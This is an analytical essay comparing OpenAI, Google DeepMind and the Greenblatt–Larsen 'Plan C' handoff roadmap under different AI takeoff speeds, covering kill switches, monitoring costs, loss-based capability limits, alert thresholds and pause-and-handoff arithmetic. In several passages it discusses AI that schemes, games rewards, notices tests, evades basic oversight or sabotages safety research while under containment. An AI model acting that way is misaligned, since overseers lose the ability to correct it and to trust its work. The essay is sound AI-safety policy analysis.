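By November, OpenAI had a much faster way to stop a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's safeguards from training to release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), training now runs offline, the system automatically stops a job if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

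Giving the order can take longer. Under the rules it published in August, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A dangerous job could therefore run for about an hour after it is detected. An hour is negligible even in a three-month takeoff, but AI systems can do more in that time as they become faster and more numerous, and ten thousand copies of a model can do more than a year's work in an hour.

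After the halt, OpenAI has to decide whether to resume and under what conditions. This took three weeks in August and 11 days in September. Its internal safety group advises, its leaders decide, and a committee of its board oversees them. A faster kill switch doesn't speed up this process, but it lets OpenAI take its time, provided it is willing to leave the job switched off.

That willingness would be hard to maintain in a fast takeoff. If three generations of models arrived in three months and OpenAI paused for three weeks after each, takeoff would last about five months, and competitors that didn't pause would be far ahead by the end.

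Monitoring also takes a lot of compute, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the compute used to run the models being monitored. If OpenAI monitored all its AI researchers at this rate on a fixed stock of chips, it could run only 83% as many of them (1 ÷ 1.2). Under the square-root model of research described earlier, research would slow to about 91% of its pace without monitoring. An otherwise identical competitor that skipped monitoring would finish takeoff nine days sooner in the fast case, less than two months sooner in the middle case and almost a year sooner in the slow case. OpenAI would therefore come under much more pressure to cut monitoring in a decade-long race than in a short one.

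### What loss measures

OpenAI's proposal for shared limits uses a number from pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the calculation takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 50% gives 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30. The average over all the tokens in a test text is the loss, also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

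On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), although they help competitors see where OpenAI stands. The losses are measured on OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) and *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) list the main values. The perplexities and probabilities below follow from these values.

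| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Abilities OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Models below 0.8 | under 0.80 | under 2.23 | over 45% | Transformative cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solving long-open mathematical problems |
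| The range ahead | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Small differences in loss compound over a long text. A model with a loss of 0.70 gives the average 100-token passage about 400 times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.76 does (e^(0.06 × 100)). Text also contains some unpredictability that no model can remove, which sets a floor on loss. Nobody knows where that floor is, and Pachocki expects small improvements to bring larger jumps in ability as models approach it.

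### The proposed limits

Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not to pass each one until they reach a concrete safety milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage at length. Pachocki gives no number for the first limit but expects new transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, without knowing what they will be. By then, he also expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well and models to be better at noticing when they are being tested. OpenAI's 35-second halt depends on such methods, because no one will order a halt over a problem the monitors miss.

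In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence may become. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. On this view, solving alignment would not be enough to justify lifting every limit.

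Neither essay names an outside body to check that developers comply, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). OpenAI's separate policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, lists "pacing the frontier" as a goal but leaves concrete proposals for later. OpenAI expects governments to help by changing incentives and making it easier for companies to monitor one another.

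### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic cofounder Jared Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing his company's own loss curve. But he pointed out that each company measures loss on its own code, so the numbers aren't comparable (The Rupture Brief).

The companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 76. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.58. The second company would appear to have passed a limit of 0.70 that the first had not.

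A fairly simple solution to this problem is for developers to divide by the number of characters and for an outside group to test every model on the same secret text. Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators inside companies, and OpenAI had already begun to do so. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first groups to examine its safeguards from the inside.

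Kaplan's other objection is more serious. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The whole difference comes from later training. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's curve barely moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress through 2025.

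Kaplan argues that if developers capped only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI's conduct supports this. In August, the training it paused was reinforcement learning, and it warned that models can learn to collect high rewards without doing what the developer intended.

Pachocki also asked for other measurements, and acknowledged that letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without lowering its loss. Kaplan's objection therefore doesn't defeat the proposal, but it shows how much the proposal depends on those unnamed measurements. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much capabilities rise without a fall in loss, using models whose files anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capabilities rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier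 of such models, with a range of 35% to 75%. If this held for the leading companies, a cap on loss alone would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. A three-month takeoff would last about six months, or nearly nine if the figure were 35%. Companies under a cap would also work harder on later training, so the true effect would probably be smaller.

### Whether a capability limit works at any speed

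A capability limit is attractive because it adjusts to the pace of progress. If progress speeds up, a limit set at a loss of 0.70 comes into force sooner, while Anthropic's safety deadlines don't change. The limit also applies whether people or AI did the research. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who prefers to base pacing on loss rather than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A limit on compute would not account for those gains.

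Developers can also easily measure loss in time to act on it. In its GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI described predicting the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A developer can also watch the loss fall during training and stop at the limit. But nobody has been able to predict which abilities will appear at which loss, so developers might set the limit too high or too low.

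Developers might also fail to agree on a limit in time. OpenAI's loss fell from about GPT-4's level in late 2025 to 0.76 or lower by November 2026, a drop of about 0.15 in a year. At that rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, or in two and a half if progress doubled. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. Developers haven't agreed on a limit or a milestone, and when Altman talked in September about coordinating a pause with competitors, there were doubts about whether they would reach consensus (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026).

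Suppose they do agree, and the limit is 12 months away at today's pace. Suppose also that the safety milestone needs 12 months of research from now, however fast capabilities improve. If developers reach the limit sooner, they have to wait there until the research is finished.

| Pace of progress compared with today | Months until developers reach the limit | Months they must then wait |
|---|---|---|
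| A quarter | 48 | 0 |
| The same | 12 | 0 |
| Twice | 6 | 6 |
| Four times | 3 | 9 |

A capability limit therefore makes the response test easier to pass by making the duration test harder. In a slow takeoff, researchers reach the milestone before AI reaches the limit, so the limit causes no delay. In a fast one, developers must wait nine months to make progress that they could make in weeks. AI could shorten the wait by helping with the safety research, but the wait never ends if the milestone is unreachable. OpenAI's pauses so far have lasted between 11 days and a few weeks. On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026). These delays are real sacrifices, but they are much shorter than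 nine months.

The leading developer reaches the limit first and loses its lead while it waits. A competitor six months behind at today's pace would catch up in six weeks if progress were four times as fast. For the remaining seven and a half months, the limit would hold only if both kept waiting. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without them, and Anthropic's firmest promises to delay also depend on what competitors do, so one company crossing the limit could give both OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to follow.

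A fast takeoff at least keeps the number of companies small, since the few well-funded laboratories at the frontier might be the only ones able to reach the capability limit within three months. OpenAI wants American safety law to cover only those laboratories, although Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, expects models from around the world, including open ones, to keep getting closer to today's frontier. Over ten years, as chips improve and efficient methods spread, many developers that never signed the agreement could reach the limit too.

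## Google DeepMind's plan and its assumption of continuous progress

A capability limit is useful only if AI approaches it gradually enough for developers to stop in time. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, bases its whole safety plan on gradual progress, and it is unusually open about what it takes for granted. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, list five assumptions:

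- Developers will keep using today's basic methods, in which AI systems learn from large amounts of data and compute.
- AI won't stop improving when it matches the most capable people.
- Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, but it could be by 2030.
- AI that automates research could start a feedback loop and greatly speed up progress.
- Progress is approximately continuous, meaning that general ability won't jump far unless compute, data or research effort does.

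Google DeepMind's plan addresses AI that is as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues leave the new dangers of superintelligence to later research, which they expect AI to help with. The plan therefore covers the early part of takeoff and relies on developers using what they learn then to handle the rest.

### Continuous progress can still be very fast

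Google DeepMind's plan depends on AI progress being continuous. If AI went in one step from today's chatbots to doing all human work, Shah and colleagues think they would very likely have missed some major problem. The plan can tolerate smaller jumps, as long as they are rare and confined to narrow skills.

None of this limits how fast AI improves in calendar time. In the toy model of the feedback loop with r = 2, progress is continuous, because software becomes four times as efficient every time the research total doubles. But a safety team that studied the latest AI once per doubling would have a year for its first study and about three weeks for its fifth.

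Shah and colleagues accept this. They think there is a significant chance that automated research will make AI capabilities jump suddenly in calendar time, and they consider this compatible with continuity because research effort would jump too. They also cite estimates of r from other kinds of software. The best data come from computer chess, where r was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. At 0.83, each doubling would take about 12% longer than the last, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a value above 1.

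The evidence for continuity is fairly good. Large jumps are rare in the history of technology, especially where many people are trying to improve the same thing. One study cited in the plan predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the compute. Performance on individual tasks is less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to over 90% accuracy in one step. In the two cases they describe, that step used roughly ten times as much training compute or more.

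Most such studies vary only the scale of training. Someone could also find a cheap new way to make an existing model more capable. If that person worked outside the company, the new abilities could spread before anyone had tested them.

The assumption is also hard to disprove. Research effort includes work done by AI, which outsiders can't measure, so a developer could explain almost any sudden improvement by saying that effort must have risen.

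### What depends on gradual progress

Google DeepMind plans only for abilities that could plausibly appear over the next few increases in scale. It leaves more remote dangers for later, since safeguards are much easier to design once people know how an ability arises. Each generation of models is also a chance to find mistakes in the plan. Planning in stages avoids a lot of wasted work, but in a fast takeoff the next generation could arrive before anyone has finished studying the current one.

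The company also wants to use forecasts to prepare safeguards in advance. For example, it might improve its detection of misuse before models become expert hackers, or isolate models better before they can copy themselves to outside computers. It favours safeguards it can quickly add to its existing training methods, which it calls an "anytime" approach. This approach reduces the preparation time in the response test and is the part of the plan best suited to a fast takeoff.

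As AI becomes more capable, people will need its help to judge its work. In one method, two copies of a model look for flaws in each other's answers and explain them to a human judge. If one copy hides a subtle error, the other should expose it. Shah and colleagues think this could let overseers supervise AI moderately more capable than themselves, though perhaps not superintelligence. Continuous progress matters because a large jump in capability could produce a model that its overseers can't supervise. Without such a jump, each aligned model can help align the next, which they call bootstrapping.

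Google DeepMind also wants AI to speed up safety research so that it keeps pace with capabilities research. It expects AI to help both about equally at first, because both involve running experiments and building datasets. But people must still make some of the decisions. Suppose that, in the r = 2 example, each doubling requires nine months of safety work that AI can do and one month of human judgment, and that AI does its share four times as fast after each doubling. During the second doubling, the work takes 9 ÷ 4 + 1 = 3.25 months, and six are available. During the fifth, AI finishes its share in about a day, but the human judgment still takes a month and only about three weeks are available.

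### How much warning the alert thresholds give

Google's tripwire plan is its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Version 3.1 is dated 17 April 2026 and refers to the 2025 plan for details of its safeguards. It was still the newest version in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

The framework's main thresholds are critical capability levels, at which a model without extra safeguards could contribute to severe harm. The new version adds lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe harm. One of these covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that they could seriously undermine human control.

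Google also sets an alert threshold "marginally earlier" than each critical level, to catch models that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If those assessments are six months apart and the margin is exactly six months of progress, Google has six months to prepare when it tests a model that has just passed the alert threshold. But a model that falls just short passes the threshold the next day, unnoticed, and reaches the critical level when the next assessment is due. In terms of the response test, detection has used up the whole gap, so Google has no time to prepare. If progress is twice as fast, the model reaches the critical level after three months, and Google doesn't find out for another three.

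Google can gain more time to prepare by testing more often. It runs lighter checks after each round of later training, and it says it may test more frequently or move the alert thresholds if progress speeds up. With monthly tests and the same margin, it would have at least five months to prepare at the old pace, two months at double the pace and two weeks at four times the pace. Google would have to notice the acceleration and choose to act on it, and outsiders would have little influence over that decision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, describes the new version as an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

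Two weeks is a short time, particularly since Google says it may choose the specific safeguards only when a model reaches the level. For AI that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams, Google recommends security that includes isolating the model's weights and hardening data centres. Putting this in place could easily take longer than the whole fast case. Google says the entire industry must adopt this level of security, but it allows itself weaker security if that matches how others protect similar models.

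In cybersecurity, the alert threshold has given Google at least one more model's worth of warning than the worst case above. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro reached the threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached it and was better at hacking, but was still below the critical level, according to the model card quoted by ConductAtlas, a regulatory analysis site.

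The thresholds for automated research are less reassuring, because a model reaches the lower one only after Google has used it to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. The alert threshold might catch the acceleration sooner, but Google only has to make a full assessment before a new model's first external release, and a takeoff could begin with unreleased models. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public. As with Anthropic's pause on releases, Google's own researchers could still use the model.

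Once Google finds that a model has reached either research threshold, its rules require it to approve a safety case before using the model to automate AI research. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of Google's AI research as a whole in October, although AI was automating some parts of it. The thresholds apply to Google's own models, so an acceleration at a competitor, like the one METR found at Anthropic, wouldn't trigger them.

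### What a ten-year takeoff would change

In a slow takeoff, Google DeepMind would learn much more from each generation of models, but some of its other assumptions might stop being true. Shah and colleagues' argument that today's methods will remain dominant extends only to 2030, while a ten-year takeoff that began in 2027 would last until 2037. If today's methods stopped working, the danger would mostly fade too, but if a new approach replaced them, much of the plan would no longer apply.

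The plan for preventing misuse also assumes that dangerous abilities will appear in models built by a few large developers. Over ten years, people might learn to get the same abilities by combining components that anyone can reproduce, and safeguards on Google's models wouldn't stop them.

Google DeepMind's plan excludes research that might take many years to produce results, such as mathematical proofs that AI systems behave as intended, because Shah and colleagues want safeguards that are ready soon. They still think such research is worth funding. Leaving it out would matter little in a three-month takeoff, but in a ten-year one it could be the omission the company regrets most.

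### Eight conditions that must all hold

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, a 2026 essay, calls Google's plan the best from any leading AI company but argues that too many things have to go right for it to work. The essay lists eight such conditions, at least four of which would be harder to meet in a fast takeoff. Its author drafted it soon after Google's plan came out and was unsure whether companies had changed their plans since.

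| Condition | Harder in a fast takeoff? |
|---|---|
| AI doesn't improve in unexpectedly large jumps | Not necessarily |
| There is time to develop safeguards once new abilities appear | Yes |
| Someone can tell which level of ability is dangerous | Yes |
| Tests reveal dangerous abilities | Yes |
| The AI that helps with alignment is aligned, or its misalignment is easy to spot, or it doesn't need to be aligned | Yes |
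| Google uses enough compute for alignment research | Unclear |
| AI capable enough to solve alignment doesn't itself threaten humanity's survival | Not necessarily |
| AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment | Not necessarily |

If each of the eight conditions independently has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold is 0.9^8, or about 43%. For a 90% chance that all eight hold, each would need to be about 98.7% likely.

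But the conditions aren't really independent. With plenty of time, Google will probably find it easier both to recognise dangerous abilities and to develop safeguards. If each of eight conditions has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all hold could be as high as 90%, if they always fail together, or as low as 20%, if no two ever fail together.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a fast takeoff. Each of the four conditions marked "yes" has a 58% chance of holding if takeoff is fast and 98% if it isn't, so its overall chance is still 90%. The eight conditions are otherwise independent. The chance that they all hold is about 50% overall, but 61% if takeoff isn't fast and only 7% if it is. The correlation raises the plan's overall chance of success but makes it much more likely to fail if takeoff is fast.

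Google DeepMind could also reply that if it fails to train an aligned model, it still intends to limit the harm by restricting what the model can access and monitoring what it does. If this worked in half of the cases where the eight conditions didn't all hold, the 43% would rise to about 72%. The essay credits the plan for this but calls for more fallbacks, including within each part.

The second line of defense can't fully replace the first. Shah and colleagues say that only an aligned model makes bootstrapping possible, because a misaligned one might sabotage safety research in ways that are hard to detect. Restrictions and monitoring might prevent a disaster with the current model but not give Google a trustworthy assistant for building the next one. In a slow takeoff, people could use the extra time to do more of the research themselves. In a fast one, they would have to slow development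 down or go ahead with a model they don't trust.

### Separate plans for different speeds

The essay calls for "breadth-first" plans, in which a company takes several measures that depend on different conditions. If three measures each have a 50% chance of working, a plan that needs only one of them has an 87.5% chance of success, while a plan that needs all three has a 12.5% chance. These figures again assume that the measures succeed or fail independently, but a very fast takeoff could defeat all three at once. One commenter on the essay doubts that any plan would help if a single 16-hour training run could produce vastly superhuman AI without warning, but thinks the evidence on how AI improves with scale makes this unlikely. The commenter adds that Anthropic's models improved steadily over time except for Mythos, which was also much larger. Because of its size, Mythos fits the continuity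 assumption, but capability still rose abruptly over time.

Fallbacks also draw on the same limited staff and compute, so no company can prepare equally well for everything. The essay recommends a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher as the broadest plan published so far. The report considers four possible futures and favours building the means to halt AI development.

The essay also recommends that governments require companies to plan for every item on a list of possible futures, and suggests requiring a different plan for each takeoff speed. Google's plan for a fast takeoff could specify which safeguards must be finished before AI takes over the company's research, and require a stop whenever human review falls behind. Its plan for a slow takeoff could fund long-term research and set dates for checking whether today's methods still dominate.

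Google wouldn't know at first whether it needed the plan for a fast takeoff or a slow one, and a study like METR's would take most of the time available in a fast takeoff. Google would therefore have to start with the fast plan and relax it if takeoff proved slow, because if it started with the slow plan, it might not have time to switch.

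## Using a lead over rivals to have AI do the safety research

A company that stops because human review has fallen behind can use its lead over the next developer to catch up. In the plan built on this idea, a responsible company in the lead improves its AI until the AI can do safety research, then pauses and uses most of its lead for that research. It then makes a handoff, letting AI systems run AI development and its safety work.

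Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote a detailed roadmap for this plan, which they call a very rough draft. It accompanies *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Like Google DeepMind, they want each generation of AI to help align the next, but they add a rule for when to stop and a time budget for the stop.

### Plans A to D

AI 2040 ranks its plans by how much political will each needs. Kokotajlo, a co-author, describes them in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July. Plan D needs the least will, because AI companies keep racing. In Plan C, the leader slows down by only a few months so that it still finishes first. In Plan B, the United States also tries to make the lead last longer by holding back Chinese AI, perhaps through sabotage. Plan A is a verified agreement between the United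 States and China that delays superintelligence by about a decade.

The roadmap is for Plan C. Greenblatt and Larsen assume a responsible company is ahead and rivals would overtake it within 1 to 12 months. They also assume its leaders would accept major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but would lean towards continuing.

### The four phases

The first phase, preparation, lasts until AI speeds up the company's AI research labour more than threefold, or can do nearly all the work that a fairly senior research engineer did in early 2025. Anthropic has probably passed this point already, since METR's measurements and the staff's own estimates both suggest at least a fourfold speed-up.

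In the second phase, AI can greatly speed up safety research, but it could also do serious harm if it has goals of its own. The company contains and monitors AI it doesn't yet trust, while getting as much safety work out of it as possible. The roadmap includes an estimate that safety research would go about three times as fast, on average, while the speed-up in AI research labour rises from 3x to 15x.

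In the third phase, the pause, the company stops making its AI more capable in general and tries to find out whether it can trust the AI with the rest of the job. This is hard because most of the job is work that people can't easily check, such as deciding which alignment methods will still work on smarter systems. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest testing the AI on similar problems whose answers people can check. The company could give an AI only what people knew in 2005 and judge its ideas about AI strategy with hindsight. It could also ask an AI to design a rocket without testing anything, then build the rocket and see if it flies.

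A scheming AI, which pretends to be aligned while pursuing other goals, would try to pass all these tests. The company would therefore also study models it had deliberately made deceptive, and hope that what it learned applied to unintended deception.

In the fourth phase, which begins with the handoff, the AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, deal with threats from outside the company, and decide on strategy. They might give rivals an alignment method, if it takes few enough resources that rivals would use it. Otherwise the AI systems would have to stay ahead of those rivals or find a way to stop them.

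### Where to stop

By default, the company pauses when its AI is just capable enough that a handoff could work if the AI were also aligned. Such an AI can at least automate AI research and technical safety work, so the pause starts around the beginning of takeoff. Pausing earlier would leave the company with weaker AI assistants. A more capable AI would be harder to supervise, and Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that it would speed up the research much, because people would still need time to understand the results.

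Under this plan, the company would stop before the default capability level if it couldn't safely contain its AI up to that point, although it would accept some extra danger at this stage to save time for later. A company with an unusually long lead could pause before the default level and again at it. Poor security is another reason to slow down early. If Chinese developers advance mainly by stealing American models and methods, American companies lose almost nothing by slowing down, because the Chinese developers would slow down too.

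The company should continue past the default level if it is confident that its alignment methods will work on smarter AI and it still has research to finish. It might also continue if it wants something other than a handoff and needs more capable AI to get it. In the last, desperate case, the company's leaders insist on training ever more capable models, and its safety team may have to wait for a smarter assistant because it can't do the research in time with the current one.

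### What a handoff requires

The AI that takes over the safety research doesn't need to be perfect. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes the hope that it will be aligned and wise enough to make its successors more so, with each generation correcting some of the faults of the last. Nobody knows how good the first generation has to be. A reasonable target is AI that matches the best human safety researchers in judgment and tries as hard as they would to make things go well.

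Redwood Research favours handing safety research to AI that is only slightly more capable than the minimum needed. Smarter AI would work faster, perhaps 500 times as fast as people instead of 20, but this would save little time because people need at least a few months to make the handoff safe. Smarter AI is also more likely to be scheming.

Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to do nearly the opposite. Handing over control sounds more frightening than building a better model, so a company may keep improving its AI and delay the handoff until people can no longer follow what the AI is doing. The AI would then be in charge even though nobody had checked that it was ready.

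### How much research a lead buys

If the lead is L months, the company keeps R months in reserve for after the handoff, and AI makes safety research S times as fast, then the pause yields this many months of research at human pace:

(L − R) × S

Redwood Research tentatively estimates that AI that starts out well has a more than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. If a company has a six-month lead, keeps one month in reserve and does research five times faster, it gets (6 − 1) × 5 = 25 months' worth of research. With a twelve-month lead, it gets 55 months' worth.

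The fivefold figure is consistent with the roadmap. Safety research is harder to check than other AI research, so AI probably speeds it up less. One estimate in the roadmap assumes the safety speed-up is the AI research speed-up raised to the power of 0.6, which turns a fifteenfold speed-up into a fivefold one. Larsen's 80% range for the AI research speed-up at the default stopping level is 5 to 100 times, which by the same formula is about 2.6 to 16 times for safety research.

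| Lead (months) | Length of pause (months) | Research at 2.6 times human pace (months) | At 5 times | At 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 32 |
| 6 | 5 | 13 | 25 | 80 |
| 12 | 11 | 29 | 55 | 176 |

Whether any of this is enough depends on how much research alignment needs, and published guesses vary widely. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo dismisses the idea of solving alignment in three months, even with expert AI help ("Most things take more than three months"), and thinks it would probably take more than a year with that help and more than a decade for people working without AI. Another member of the AI 2040 team suggests the science might need hundreds or thousands of years of progress at human speed.

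In the table, a six-month lead never yields a decade's worth of research, and a twelve-month lead does so only with the largest speed-up. A century's worth would require a 109-fold speed-up with a twelve-month lead, or a 240-fold speed-up with a six-month lead. By contrast, AI could put tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment under Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). That figure counts many AI researchers working at once, so it isn't directly comparable with years of progress.

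The plan's best defence is that during the pause, the company only has to produce AI that it can trust to continue the alignment work, not solve alignment for superintelligence. 25 months of research might be enough if such AI is possible near human level. But if the first generation has to be nearly perfect, the company would have to solve the whole problem during the pause, which is much too short for that.

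### Which input matters most

People have to do some of the research themselves, which limits how much AI can speed it up. If they must do a tenth of it at their own pace, even infinitely fast AI can't make the whole more than ten times as fast. An eleven-month pause would then yield at most 110 months of research, or about nine years.

Suppose the company has a six-month lead, its AI works 20 times as fast as people, and people must do 10% of the research. The overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 20), or about 6.9, so the five-month pause yields 34 months of research at human speed.

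| Change | Research during the pause (months) |
|---|---|
| None | 34 |
| AI works twice as fast | 41 |
| People do 5% of the research instead of 10% | 51 |
| The lead is 12 months instead of 6 | 76 |

Doubling the lead helps most, and making the AI faster helps least. A company has limited control over its lead, which also depends on its rivals. It has more control over the human share of the work, which it can reduce by building good tests before the pause begins.

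The AI can also help lengthen the lead. Greenblatt and Larsen want it to develop technology for verifying international agreements and to produce clear demonstrations of danger that might persuade governments to slow other developers down.

### What takeoff speed changes

The same technical lead lasts less time when rivals are moving faster. For example, a rival might need six months to catch up at today's pace, while the company has a fivefold speed-up and keeps one month in reserve.

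| Rival's pace compared with today | Lead (months) | Length of pause (months) | Research at human pace (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 24 | 23 | 115 |
| The same | 6 | 5 | 25 |
| Twice | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Four times | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

A rival that moves four times as fast cuts the research to a tenth, because the reserve takes up most of the remaining lead. The company could keep a smaller reserve, but then its AI would have less room for error after the handoff.

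How takeoff speed affects AI's ability to speed up safety research depends on why takeoff is fast or slow. Redwood Research expects work on making AI trustworthy to benefit more from extra labour, relative to extra compute, than capabilities research does. If takeoff is slow because developers lack compute for experiments, AI could still speed up safety research considerably, which would be very good for this plan. If takeoff is slow because AI has poor research judgment, AI won't help much with safety research either.

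People don't check results any faster in a fast takeoff, because checking depends on human judgment, which AI can't readily replace until people trust the AI. Redwood Research expects that testing AI before a handoff would be "a huge mess" if people had to do it in a few months, and much easier if a slower takeoff or a coordinated pause gave them a few years.

The company must also notice in time that it should stop. In the fast case, a company that took as long to recognise the default stopping level as METR took to estimate Anthropic's speed-up would recognise it roughly a week or two before superintelligence. If it did stop on time, a five-month pause would turn a three-month takeoff into an eight-month one, but would lengthen a ten-year takeoff by only 4%.

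After the handoff, a slower takeoff uses up more of the lead. If the AI systems spend 10% more time on each advance than rivals do, to keep their successors aligned, they lose 0.3 months of lead over the whole takeoff in the fast case, 1.8 months in the middle case and 12 months in the slow case. A one-month reserve covers only the fast case. Redwood Research points out that the AI systems could gain more lead time, for example by coordinating with foreign rivals, and hopes that the extra time spent on alignment would fall as AI labour became more plentiful.

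In a ten-year takeoff, people could also postpone the handoff and keep checking the work themselves for years. Other options might become possible, such as emulating human brains on computers so that people could think at AI speeds. Greenblatt and Larsen estimate, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years of enormous effort, even with help from powerful AI. A one-year lead is far too short for that. But a ten-year takeoff also gives a responsible company plenty of time to fall behind, and the plan is of no use to a company in second place.

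### How long leads are now

Researchers have measured the gap between the best closed models, available only through their developers' services, and the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capabilities, compared with three in its earlier figure. In October, it put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

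The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public data and eight to ten months on tests with private data. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests may be a better guide. The last column below again assumes a one-month reserve and a fivefold speed-up.

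| Measurement | Gap (months) | Research during the pause (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | 3 | 10 |
| Epoch AI, general capabilities | 4 | 15 |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | 6–7 | 25–30 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 | 15–25 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 | 35–45 |

All these gaps are within the roadmap's range of 1 to 12 months, but none is one top American company's lead over another, which could easily be shorter. If Anthropic were only a month ahead of OpenAI, it would have no time to use for safety research unless OpenAI paused too. The usable lead is the lead over the nearest rival that won't pause, so an agreement among the top few companies to pause could lengthen it to something like the gaps in the table.

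The measured gaps also reflect past progress, whereas Greenblatt and Larsen define the lead as the time until rivals would overtake, which includes any acceleration during the pause. A rival that automates its own research could close a six-month gap in much less than six months. But the leader may have unreleased models that make its true lead longer. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo argues that Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress, so they would slow down if the Americans did.

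### Whether a leader would spend its lead

The plan requires a company to give up its advantage just when that advantage is worth the most. Its investors and many of its staff would want it to use the new AI to pull further ahead. It also wouldn't know exactly how long its lead was, because rivals keep their best models secret. Every week of the pause, it would find new reasons to think one of them was about to catch up.

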